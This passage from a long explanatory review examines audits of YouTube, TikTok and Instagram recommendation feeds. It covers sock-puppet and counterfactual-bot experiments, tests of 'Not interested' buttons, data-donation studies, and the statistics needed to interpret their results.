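R is the number of follows for conservative figures and L the number for liberal ones, so a video with 30 conservative and 10 liberal follows scores +0.5. The researchers divided the scale, which runs from −1 to +1, into five bands from very left to very right. Each of 100,000 puppets watched 100 videos from a single band, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers then recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage, started the puppet on a random video from the training pool, and let it play whatever YouTube queued next, to a depth of 20 videos.

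The homepage clearly reflected the training. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right puppets and a very-left video for 58.0% of very-left puppets. Among the first eight recommendations, the shares fell to 48.0% and 33.6%. The puppets had watched only videos from their own band, so these homepages were more mixed than their watch histories.

Further along the trail, the videos became only slightly more extreme. The average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. However, these averages include only videos in the puppet's own band. The very-right band starts at +0.6, which leaves little room for movement, and any very-right videos recommended to a centrist puppet would have been left out of its average.

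Haroon and colleagues measured that kind of straying separately, using lists of channels that earlier researchers had given labels such as "Conspiracy", "QAnon" and "Alt-right", but also "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative". They called all of these channels problematic and left them out of the puppets' training. The channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of puppets met at least one. The last figure is much higher than the others because small chances add up over many videos. If each of 20 videos had an independent 2% chance of coming from such a channel, a third of viewers would meet at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%).

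This is better evidence of a push than anything in the Journal's story, because even among the centrist puppets, 32% encountered channels unlike anything they had watched. The centrists' homepages also leaned right: 44.4% of first recommendations were right or very right, and 30.1% were centrist. More than thirty other puppets watched equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos, and their homepages leaned right too. YouTube's ranking may favour right-leaning videos, or those videos may draw larger audiences.

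The puppets, which are scripted viewers, followed every recommendation. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if people always did the same. Scripted viewers can show where recommendations lead, but not how many people follow them or what those people would have watched instead.

### Replaying a real viewer's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built a comparison using real viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, whose browsing the company Nielsen had tracked between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 histories, 32 of them almost entirely centrist and 93 heavy in far-right news. Only about 1% of all the sampled histories were heavy in far-right news, so they deliberately included far more of these than a random draw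 would have.

For each history, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the order the real user had. YouTube then had the same viewing record for all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos the user had watched.
3. The other three stopped imitating the user and chose 60 videos by rule. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage.
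4. The researchers scored the partisanship of every video by its channel and compared the bots:

gap = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive gap means the user chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied, while a negative gap would mean the recommendations led the bot to more partisan videos than the user chose.

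The gap was positive under all three rules. In a regression that accounted for what each user had watched before, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. The gap was larger for users who had watched more far-right videos. Twenty more among the first 60 widened it by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation, for the top sidebar video. For centrist users the gap was small. It did not change over the 60 steps, so there was no sign that the recommender gradually drew the bots away from the users' own path.

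Some people watch several far-right videos in a row and then go on to watch more. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether the recommender causes this by overreacting to the initial burst. Their bots watched the same burst and then followed recommendations, and they generally ended up with less partisan videos than the users did. The researchers conclude that a burst signals a change in the user's taste.

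In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like that of someone who had only watched centrist content. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before the switch, the homepage adjusted even more slowly, but the sidebar did not.

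The researchers infer that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that any effect the recommender has is moderating. Such an effect would still push far-right viewers away from their revealed preferences, though few critics of YouTube would object.

The inference depends on treating the control bot's videos as the user's own choices, but the real user made those choices on YouTube, with recommendations on the screen. If recommendations in 2017 had given someone a taste for far-right channels, that taste would appear in the replay as a preference they brought with them. The experiment therefore estimates what happens when recommendations determine the next 60 videos for a person with an established taste, but not how the person acquired that taste.

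The study could also miss a rare effect. Radicalisation, as critics describe it, starts with people who aren't yet extreme, and only 32 histories were centrist. A push that affected one centrist viewer in 50 would have had about an even chance of affecting none of the 32 (0.98³² = 52%). The researchers add that they studied only desktop viewing, compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and gave every video on a channel the same score. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019, so the results can't rule out that Tufekci was right about the system she described.

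### Cooking, politics and a flat earth

TikTok has no equivalent of the replay experiment, but there is newer evidence on where its feed leads. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts from US internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Most were assigned a side on one of four topics (US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat earth). Each of these accounts searched for and watched 25 suitable videos, waited a day, then spent up to about an hour a day in the For You feed for 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its topic and side, and skipped almost everything else. It also watched any cooking videos that came up, because the researchers had included cooking as a neutral interest.

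In the first group of 32 accounts, the researchers seeded both cooking and the polarising topic. Videos on the two subjects soon made up around 70% of the feed, but nearly all were about cooking. Seeding the polarising topic again after three days made hardly any difference.

The second group, also 32 accounts, started with the polarising topic alone. The outcome depended heavily on which topic it was:

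| Topic (8 accounts each) | Videos on the topic over 15 days | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over, and passed half the feed only towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking dominated after 5 days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Held at about 60–80%, with cooking at about 25% |

The politics accounts' feeds narrowed in the way the Journal found, but they did not keep narrowing. The political share rose and then stayed roughly level, except for two periods when TikTok tried out other subjects. Accounts that had watched one side were mostly shown that side. For the other three topics, the feed moved away from the account's initial interest.

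It is unclear whether TikTok pushed these accounts towards cooking. They had never asked for cooking videos, but they rewarded them every time. A recommender that tries a bit of everything and repeats what gets rewarded will end up showing whichever rewarded videos are most plentiful, and TikTok has many cooking videos. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity fully explains the result, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have similar numbers of uses. But a hashtag count doesn't show how many of those videos take the side the accounts rewarded, or how many TikTok's moderators allow into the feed. Moderation could easily explain why accounts seeded with anti-vaccine videos saw only about two more in 15 days.

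The strongest sign of a possible political push came from a third group, four accounts that watched left- and right-leaning videos alike for nine days. On a scale from +1 (all right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning), the political videos they were shown began at about −0.7 and drifted to −0.8. A feed that responded neutrally to balanced viewing would have stayed near zero. The very small p-value makes the result look more certain than it is, because all the videos came from four accounts. The researchers note that US events at the time may have produced a surge of popular left-leaning videos.

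### Kyrgyz cartoons

In Kyrgyzstan, many parents believe that YouTube is teaching their children to speak Russian. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues tested that belief in *Empire Amplifier*. Each of their puppets posed as a child or an adult and watched ten videos in Kyrgyz or Russian, for about five minutes each. The puppets then browsed at random for eight steps, while the researchers recorded the languages of the top six recommendations at each step.

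Three of the characters kept getting recommendations mostly in the language they had started with, unlike the child who watched Kyrgyz cartoons. For that child, Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step, but by the eighth the odds that a recommendation was in Kyrgyz had fallen to a third of their starting value (95% interval 0.21 to 0.53). If half of the recommendations had been in Kyrgyz at first, that would leave a quarter. The researchers also report that this child got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than a new user gets on the homepage.

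Random browsing obscures the language preference in a puppet's viewing history, because every video it picks in another language counts as interest. A real child who wanted videos in Kyrgyz could have chosen them. But the other three characters also browsed at random and did not drift, so random browsing alone can't explain the drift.

A shortage of Kyrgyz cartoons seems unlikely to explain the drift. Escher and colleagues found more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's content on just two YouTube channels, enough for an hour a day for over three years. The drift also shrank when a puppet watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the ten cartoons, as if a parent had handed over a phone. The decline in Kyrgyz recommendations was then no longer statistically significant, and Kyrgyz stayed ahead of Russian and English throughout. Many of these recommendations were Kyrgyz films.

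The limited supply of Kyrgyz videos could have affected recommendations even though YouTube had not run out of them. A ranking compares each Kyrgyz cartoon with everything else a child might watch, and a larger pool contains more strong competitors. The researchers reply that if supply drove the recommendations, English would dominate because it is the most common language of YouTube uploads. Their own browsing test weakens this reply, because the videos that had significantly overtaken Kyrgyz ones by the eighth step were either in English or had no words.

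Other children's habits may also matter. When the team had earlier observed families in the capital, 70 of the 74 videos the children watched were in Russian. Collaborative filtering could pass that pattern on to a child who had started with Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They suggest availability and popularity as possible ones, and argue that explaining the effect would not justify it. That argument is fair if the feed is judged by what parents want for their children. The cause matters more if the claim is that YouTube's ranking is at fault, rather than its catalogue or its audience.

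### Why the studies disagree

The rule an account uses to choose videos can determine an audit's result. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch 10% far-right videos on average, and over 20 picks it has an 88% chance of watching at least one. An auditor could report that YouTube exposes most viewers to the far right. But if the auditor compares the same bot with a real user who picks a far-right video half the time, the bot looks moderate, and the auditor could report that YouTube moderates what people watch. Neither result shows how much the recommender contributed to that user's viewing, because measuring that would require a comparison with a sidebar that has no far-right videos.

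*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) reproduced this kind of disagreement in a simulation. Simulated users who blindly followed a collaborative-filtering recommender ended up with niche content, including extreme content. Those who chose by taste rarely picked it, because most of them got little out of it, and the recommender could then learn to show it less. This fits real browsing records, in which most viewers of extreme videos arrived through subscriptions, direct visits or links from other sites.

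The two large YouTube audits also measured different outcomes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues averaged partisanship over whole channels, while Haroon and colleagues counted any contact with a listed channel. These measures can give different results, because a feed can become more moderate on average while still introducing a few people to QAnon. On the question both teams studied, they roughly agree that heavy partisans got recommendations less partisan than their own viewing. YouTube's 2019 changes can't explain the remaining difference, since both audits came later.

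On TikTok, the results depend more on when the audit was done. Audits around the 2024 US election found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos, and one found this even for accounts seeded with left-leaning videos. In January 2026, the mixed accounts drifted left. A ranking that follows whatever is popular at the time could produce both results, but one with a fixed political preference would not.

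Results also vary with the topic and the signals an account sends. The Journal's bots narrowed their feeds by lingering on videos. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts passively watched partisan election videos, but their feeds barely took on a political leaning until the accounts searched for partisan channels. Yan and Wu also cite a 2025 audit by Gong and colleagues, who found that TikTok increasingly recommended more of the same for broad interests such as food and beauty. For war and mental health, they found no evidence of rabbit holes leading to extreme content.

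## Do feeds stop showing what users say they do not want?

Someone trying to give up gambling may still watch every betting video in their feed. A feed that learns mainly from watch time will show them more. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), which proposes letting users instruct their feeds in plain language, describes this as a common failure.

TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X all have a "Not interested" button for content users do not want. An auditor can press it on a test account and check whether the feed follows that stated preference or the account's viewing. This tests for misalignment more directly than testing whether the feed narrows, because the auditor can compare what the feed shows with what the account said it did not want. The European Commission leans towards the same standard when it calls for feeds to give explicit preferences more weight.

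### Skipping and pressing on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues built their TikTok audit around this conflict, using cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. In the first phase of 200 videos, the watched topic made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that watched cooking or betting, and 38% for those that watched fitness. For the baseline accounts, which skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and betting.

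The researchers then cloned the accounts that had watched a topic by copying their record of watched and skipped videos onto new accounts. Any later difference between the clones' feeds must come from how the accounts were used next or from chance. To check that cloning worked, the researchers compared one account with its four clones and with three new accounts that had no copied history. The clones received about as much cooking content as the original, and far more than the new accounts.

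In a preliminary test on cooking, six cloned accounts went through another 200 videos each. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then pressed "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last two accounts pressed it on every cooking video they recognised, so about ten presses each removed most of the cooking. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the amount of cooking left from the amount in a feed with no personalisation.

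The accounts that pressed the button gave TikTok conflicting signals, because their watch time suggested interest in the same video they rejected. They still saw less cooking than the accounts that skipped, which gave only negative signals. A feed that followed only watch time would have shown them more. This is evidence against the simplest charge of misalignment, that TikTok ignores what users say. It doesn't reveal the feed's objective, though, because a ranking built only to keep people in the app could also respond to the button if annoyed users tend to leave.

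### How solid are the percentages?

Kaplan and colleagues compared the groups with a z-test, which divides the difference between two shares by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. For keeping on watching against skipping, with 400 videos in each group and an overall cooking share of 23.25%:

z = (0.305 − 0.16) ÷ √(0.2325 × 0.7675 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 4.85

The result easily passes the researchers' threshold of significance at the 1% level, which requires z above 2.58. But the test treats the 400 videos as independent, although they came from only two accounts. Dividing z by the square root of 4.98, the illustrative design effect worked out earlier for two accounts of 200 videos, would reduce it to about 2.2, which would be significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. The real design effect is unknown, but the result would not be significant at the 1% level if ρ, the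 similarity between videos from the same account, were above about 0.013.

The gap between watching and pressing is more robust. Its z-score is about 9.6 before the adjustment and 4.3 after it.

Kaplan and colleagues ran the main experiment five times for each topic, with new accounts every time, which provides better evidence than any single test. Pressing the button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting) and about equally well in the other five. If the differences were due to chance, skipping should have done significantly better about as often, but it never did.

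### When the account starts watching again

In the third phase, some of the accounts resumed watching videos on the topic, while otherwise identical accounts kept skipping them or pressing the button. The researchers called it a relapse if the account that had resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic over the next 200 videos.

| Topic (5 runs each) | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not interested" |
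|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 2 | 1 |

Each of these comparisons is between two accounts. With the same illustrative design effect, the test would find a relapse where none existed in about one run in eight, or about two of 15. Chance therefore can't explain the 11 relapses after skipping. The five after pressing the button are less certain, and the single betting relapse could easily be a false alarm.

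Betting videos came back the least, which is reassuring because betting is the topic a user might most need to escape. TikTok restricts when accounts can share gambling content, and there are fewer betting videos than cooking videos, but betting still filled 44.5% of the feed in the first phase.

A relapse can also have an innocent explanation. A person who marks cooking videos as "Not interested" in March and watches them eagerly in June has probably changed their mind, and continuing to hide the videos would serve them badly. Someone who goes back to watching betting videos may also have changed their mind, or may be failing to keep a resolution. TikTok cannot tell a change of mind from a broken resolution by watch time.

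Kaplan and colleagues did not compare the relapsing accounts with an account that had no earlier interest in the topic and began watching it at the same moment. If the topic returned to the relapsing accounts faster than it reached the other account, that would be evidence that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest through the 200 videos during which those accounts signalled that they did not want it. Without that comparison, a relapse may show only that TikTok recommends cooking videos to any account that watches them.

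Unlike people, the bots also pressed the button on every video they recognised, which probably made it look more effective than it is for most users. On the other hand, a person might take up a new interest that crowds out the old one, and the bots did not. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically significant reduction can still fall short of what users expect, so their results don't contradict people who complain that the button doesn't work.

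### The same buttons on YouTube, with opposite results

Four years earlier, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested feedback buttons with real people. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. A random draw decided what the button did for each volunteer. For the control group, it did nothing. For each of four other groups, it sent YouTube a different message: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history".

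According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 volunteers took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video, about five each on average. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs of videos, each with one rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. They marked the later video as a bad recommendation if it was too similar to the rejected one.

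Tubefilter (2022) reported that 39% of the judged pairs in the control group were bad. The figure was 35% for "Dislike" and "Not interested", 28% for removing the video from the history, and 22% for "Don't recommend channel". These rates are high because the researchers mostly chose pairs to cover the whole range from clearly different to very similar, rather than at random. Based on a model trained on the assistants' judgements, the control group's rate across all pairs was about 2.3%. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

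Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons with sock puppets in August 2022. Each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos from one kind of channel (alt-right, antitheist, politically left or politically right), then tried one method of getting rid of such videos, up to 40 times. The table compares the two studies.

| Button | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented, against control | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
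|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for a video already watched, 30% for a recommended one |

"Not interested" came last in Mozilla's study and first in Liu and colleagues', on the same platform in the same year. Liu's bots pressed it repeatedly on one topic and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos each, perhaps on unrelated subjects, and kept watching whatever they liked, including videos similar to those they had rejected. Mozilla also counted recommendations in the sidebar next to a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any method. Sidebar recommendations have to suit the video on the screen, so they may depend less on a user's general wishes.

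The "Don't recommend channel" button has a narrower purpose. In Liu's experiment, nearly all the unwanted videos that remained after the bots used it came from channels they had not rejected. Among Mozilla's volunteers, the button reduced recommendations from the rejected channel but did not eliminate them, cutting their share of later recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

Liu's percentages come from only five accounts per topic and method, with ten homepage recommendations each. "Not interested" reduced antitheist videos from 42% to 2% of recommendations and left-wing ones from 28% to 10%, while the topic's share rose slightly or substantially in accounts that did nothing. The effect is large enough to be convincing, but the sample is too small to support the exact figure of 88%.

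The two results are compatible if the button works for someone who uses it persistently but does little for people who use it as most people do. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* went further and suggested that YouTube prefers methods that drive engagement regardless of its users' interests. Its experiment did not test YouTube's motives, and Liu's bots show that the system could respond strongly to the button. However, 44% of the US adults in Liu's survey did not know that "Not interested" existed.

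Later evidence from Instagram is less favourable but also less rigorous. Testers for *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the child-safety campaign group Fairplay, ran accounts for invented teenagers in March, June and July 2025. They found that "Not interested" had no meaningful effect on the type of content that followed. After a tester rejected a series of videos showing graphic injuries, the account kept receiving more, including some of people breaking bones. The report gives no rates for this test and describes no comparison account on which the button was not used, so the button might still have reduced the number of such videos. Meta called the report misleading, according to Reuters (2025).

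### Measuring control

All these audits try out a few methods and report how well each one works. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, offer a more general way of measuring a user's control. They build on an earlier measure called reachability:

reachability of item j = max over f of E[P(next recommendation is j | do(user reacts according to f))]

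Here f is a rule for reacting to recommendations, such as "give every jazz video five stars", and "do" means that the auditor imposes the rule instead of waiting for users who happen to behave that way. P is the probability of being shown the item, and E averages over the recommendations the user might be reacting to. Reachability is the highest probability the user can achieve with any rule. If a jazz fan can't raise the chance of being shown jazz above 1% by any behavior, the fan has very little control.

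Sharma and colleagues extended the earlier single-step measure to several steps, because a feed changes as the user reacts to it. Their future reachability concerns what a user could still achieve from now on, while past reachability concerns what the user would be seeing now if they had reacted differently. Past reachability is harder to measure because nobody can rerun a real user's past, although an auditor can come close with cloned accounts.

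For unwanted content, an auditor could reverse the measure and look for the lowest probability a user can achieve. In the TikTok cooking test, pressing the button reduced cooking content to 4.75%, so the lowest achievable share for such an account was at most about that. Some untested method might have reduced it further. Likewise, Fairplay's audit found that one button failed, but this doesn't show that every other method would fail.

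Reachability doesn't measure how much effort control takes. A feed could score perfectly even if users could remove betting videos only by finding a hidden menu and pressing a button 40 times. Someone worried about users' interests would want to know how much of the possible control a person gets from, say, five presses.

The framework's other measure is stability, or how little a user's recommendations change when other users alter their ratings. In an unstable system, strangers or manipulators can reshape a user's feed even if the user does nothing. Collaborative filtering makes some of this influence unavoidable. Sharma and colleagues compared matrix factorisation, a standard collaborative method, with a neural network that takes the order of a user's ratings into account. Matrix factorisation gave users better reachability but was less stable. Making a feed more responsive to its user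 may therefore also make it more responsive to other people.

### Users who train their feeds

These measures treat a user's reactions as strategic, and many users apparently see them that way too. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to steer future recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the results for 657. Everyone listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no hint.

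Everyone's songs came from the same random pool, so the algorithm's actual behaviour could not explain any difference between the groups. People who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Those without a hint averaged roughly halfway between the two.

Participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask. Cen and colleagues reply that the hint about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them. They had also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. This group gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped more songs within five seconds and used the player's other controls more, though no instruction had mentioned those controls. The effects may not be the same size over years on TikTok as in a short paid session, but nearly half the participants said that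 they steer their feeds in everyday life, some by ignoring content they like for fear of getting too much of it.

Such users weaken the case for treating behaviour as revealed preference. People may skip a favourite song, and a platform that trains only on skips will wrongly infer that they dislike it. Such users also help explain the seemingly odd behaviour of Kaplan's bots, which watched a video to the end before rejecting it. A person might watch a whole betting video because they enjoyed it, then press the button because they didn't want to be shown more like it.

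### Innocent reasons for disobeying the button

A feed can keep showing people what they say they do not want even if it ranks nothing above their interests. One reason is that explicit feedback is rare. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube's own controls to give negative feedback about 37 times for every 1,000 videos they watched, while every video produced a watch time. People who join a study of unwanted recommendations probably complain more than most, so the usual rate may be even lower. A model therefore has far less data for predicting who will reject a video than for predicting who will finish it.

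Platforms, however, partly control how rare this feedback is. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 without the button. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback, but among those with 50 or fewer submissions, the rate rose significantly, from 23 to 50. On TikTok, by contrast, users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find "Not interested". Richer controls would not necessarily produce more feedback. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of new feed controls, nine of ten participants used buttons on individual posts, but only four wrote a request in their own words.

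A button press is also ambiguous, since someone who rejects a cooking video may dislike the recipe, the presenter or the whole subject. In response to Mozilla's study, YouTube said that its controls deliberately do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. Ricks and McCrosky themselves conceded that one press should perhaps not suppress a topic permanently, and that what a user watches afterwards may justify bringing it back. Some people want a feed that doesn't always follow their feedback. One participant in *PILOT* liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

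The echo-chamber defence is reasonable for political opinions but much weaker for videos of broken bones. A platform unsure what a button press meant could ask whether the user wanted less of the creator or less of the subject. If a button fails only because one press carries too little information, the feed should improve with more presses, as it did for the bots on TikTok and YouTube. Neither too few presses nor a change of mind can explain why a topic keeps coming back after dozens of presses from someone who has stopped watching it.

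## What do real users' donated records show?

Researchers need records from real users to find out how people respond to a feed, because bots can only imitate those responses. They often get these records through data donation, in which users hand over a copy of the data a platform holds on them or a log of what appeared on their screens.

### Exports, extensions and screenshots

Most donation studies of TikTok rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 requires platforms to give users a copy of their personal data on request, normally within a month, and Article 20 entitles users to move their data to another platform. Platforms usually respond with a downloadable file, called an export. Users outside the EU can often get one too. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) also collected exports from users in the UK, Brazil, the US and India for *Setting the Course, but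 Forgetting to Steer*. An export covers months before the study began.

*GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension for a German research panel that records pages from the day a user installs it. It saves clicks, scrolling and a full copy of each page as the user saw it. A researcher who visited the same address later wouldn't have the user's login or see their personal recommendations. The extension has run for more than two years with over 1,000 people, who also answer surveys, but it can't record what happens inside phone apps.

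Researchers can pair screen capture with people's own reports of their feelings and intentions. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026), 145 people installed software that took a screenshot every five seconds while they used their phones, and they reported their anxiety and depression every two weeks. Over a year, the software collected 111 million images, or about 1,000 hours of screen time per person. Before it began capturing the screen, the software for *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) asked people why they had opened an app, so the researchers could compare what people did with what they had intended.

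Some panels now share their records with other researchers. The National Internet Observatory, based at Northeastern University in the US, pays people to install a browser extension or phone app. About 10,000 people have contributed browsing data since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active, according to its *For Researchers*. In May 2026, academics could apply for data on web searches, time spent on web pages, and conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. The social media and mobile app data, which an auditor of feeds would need most, had not yet been released, according to the observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026).

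### One donation, from request to analysis

In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues collected exports from 347 TikTok users in early 2022. Each participant requested the data in the app's settings and waited a few days for the file. This wait is inconvenient for any such study, so Ur, Bryson and Jennings, in *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, tell participants to save a link and return when their file is ready.

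Each participant then opened the file on the researchers' website, which removed private messages, profile details, IP addresses and purchases before anything left the participant's device. Participants had to share their viewing history but could choose which other parts to include. After consenting and uploading the remaining data, they could fill in a survey about themselves and their use of TikTok, and 96% did. They received $5 for the viewing history, $1 each for most other parts, and $4 for the survey.

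The viewing history contained only each video's web address and the time the user started watching it. The researchers looked up the videos' length, description and popularity, and found them for 83% of 4.9 million videos. The rest had been deleted or made private. To estimate how long someone had watched a video, they took the time until the next one started. If a user started a 40-second video and the next one began 10 seconds later, they estimated that the user had watched a quarter of it. They treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks, so they could not tell how long people watched the last video before each break.

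Payment also attracts cheats. Zannettou and colleagues caught 31 duplicate or near-duplicate donations that people had submitted under different email addresses.

### What the exports leave out

Karnam and colleagues checked whether exports are complete by having bots watch and like short videos on three platforms in late 2024, then comparing logs of the bots' activity with the exports. The table also draws on exports from real users.

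| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period the viewing history covers | About 6 months for some users, 15 for others | One or two weeks | Lifetime of the account |
| Details of each video | Web address | Author's name | Web address, title and author |
| Advertisements marked | No | Yes | Yes |
| List of inferred interests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of the bots' viewing in the export | 100% | All of the home feed, none of the Reels feed | 99.5% |

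An auditor therefore can't use Instagram's exports to study what people watch in Reels, its short-video feed. TikTok did best, but the test used only one account per platform, and such a test can miss gaps in the exports. All 347 exports that Zannettou and colleagues collected lacked two months of likes.

None of the exports lists the recommendations that the user saw but did not open. If someone sees twenty suggestions on YouTube and clicks on one, the export lists only that one, so an auditor can't tell whether it was the only extreme video on offer or the only moderate one. The problem is smaller on TikTok, which plays each video as soon as it appears, so the history includes videos that the user skipped after a second. However, the history doesn't show whether a video came from the For You feed, a search or a friend's message.

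An auditor could also mistake unmarked advertisements for the recommender's choices. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, ran 56 automated TikTok accounts, some of which copied the mix of likes, comments and shares in donated records. About 30% of the videos these accounts received were advertisements. If real feeds are similar, an auditor could make this mistake often.

The exports also don't explain why the platform showed a particular video. TikTok offers explanations in its app, but Sabri and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found up to 40% of them were wrong. One account was shown the explanation "You commented on similar videos", although it had never commented on anything.

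### More time on TikTok, but no more videos finished

Zannettou and colleagues' 347 donors had watched 9.2 million videos. A typical donor spent 27 minutes a day watching about 90 videos. Average daily viewing time rose from 29 minutes on a person's first day of use to more than 50 after 120 days. People also liked a growing share of videos, but the share they watched to the end hardly changed from about 45%.

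If TikTok were getting better at predicting what each person wanted to watch, that share would probably rise. The researchers suggest that prediction may be difficult, or that TikTok may deliberately mix in videos people will skip, because unpredictable rewards keep them coming back, as in gambling. The second would be a serious charge of misalignment. But trying out new subjects to learn what a user likes would also produce many skips, and users may become choosier as they see more videos. The viewing histories fit all of these explanations.

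The rise in viewing time may partly reflect who took part. The study accepted only people who still used TikTok and had at least three months of history. If half of new users lose interest and leave while the other half watch more over time, only those who stayed can donate. Someone's export may also begin after their first day on TikTok.

The donors' records also show how hard it is to judge whether a feed respects a user's choices. Over the 120 days, the average number of accounts they followed grew from 40 to 350, but videos from those accounts stayed at about 10% of what they watched. TikTok seems to have given little weight to their deliberate choice to follow an account. If watch time is the measure, TikTok was right to show them few of these videos, because they finished only 38–42% of them, compared with 44–46% of other videos. But they also liked a larger share of these videos than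 of others, which suggests TikTok should have shown them more.

### How much of a feed does past behaviour explain?

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 of these donors. They used seven rules to link a video to the user's earlier behaviour. For example, a video counted as personalised if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the user had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end. If none of the rules applied, the researchers labelled the video exploration, meaning TikTok was trying something new.

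The rules linked slightly more than half of the videos to past behaviour. Some links arise by chance because popular hashtags appear in many users' feeds. To measure this, the researchers shuffled videos between users, which removed any personalisation, and the rules still linked 20% of them. For five bots that mostly watched, liked and followed at random, the rules linked 31%. The researchers concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of videos.

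The correction for chance works as follows. If the rules link 52% of all videos, and would link 20% of unpersonalised ones by chance, then:

personalised share = (0.52 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 40%

TikTok may have chosen some or all of the other 60% with the user in mind too, because collaborative filtering can pick a video that has no hashtag in common with anything the user has watched. Vombatkere and colleagues accept that their method can underestimate personalisation for reasons like this. It can also overestimate it, since a video that shares a hashtag with one the user liked may have appeared because it was popular.

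The researchers also compared the quarter of users whose feeds the rules explained best with the quarter they explained worst. The first group liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The researchers conclude that liking and following drive personalisation most. But this result partly follows from the method, because the rules have more to match when someone likes more videos.

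The first 1,000 videos may not be typical either. In a 2025 audit, Mosnar and colleagues used bots that liked videos at random. They found that TikTok showed these bots a wide range of subjects at first, and began to concentrate on their apparent interests only after about 1,000 videos.

### Donated records and addiction

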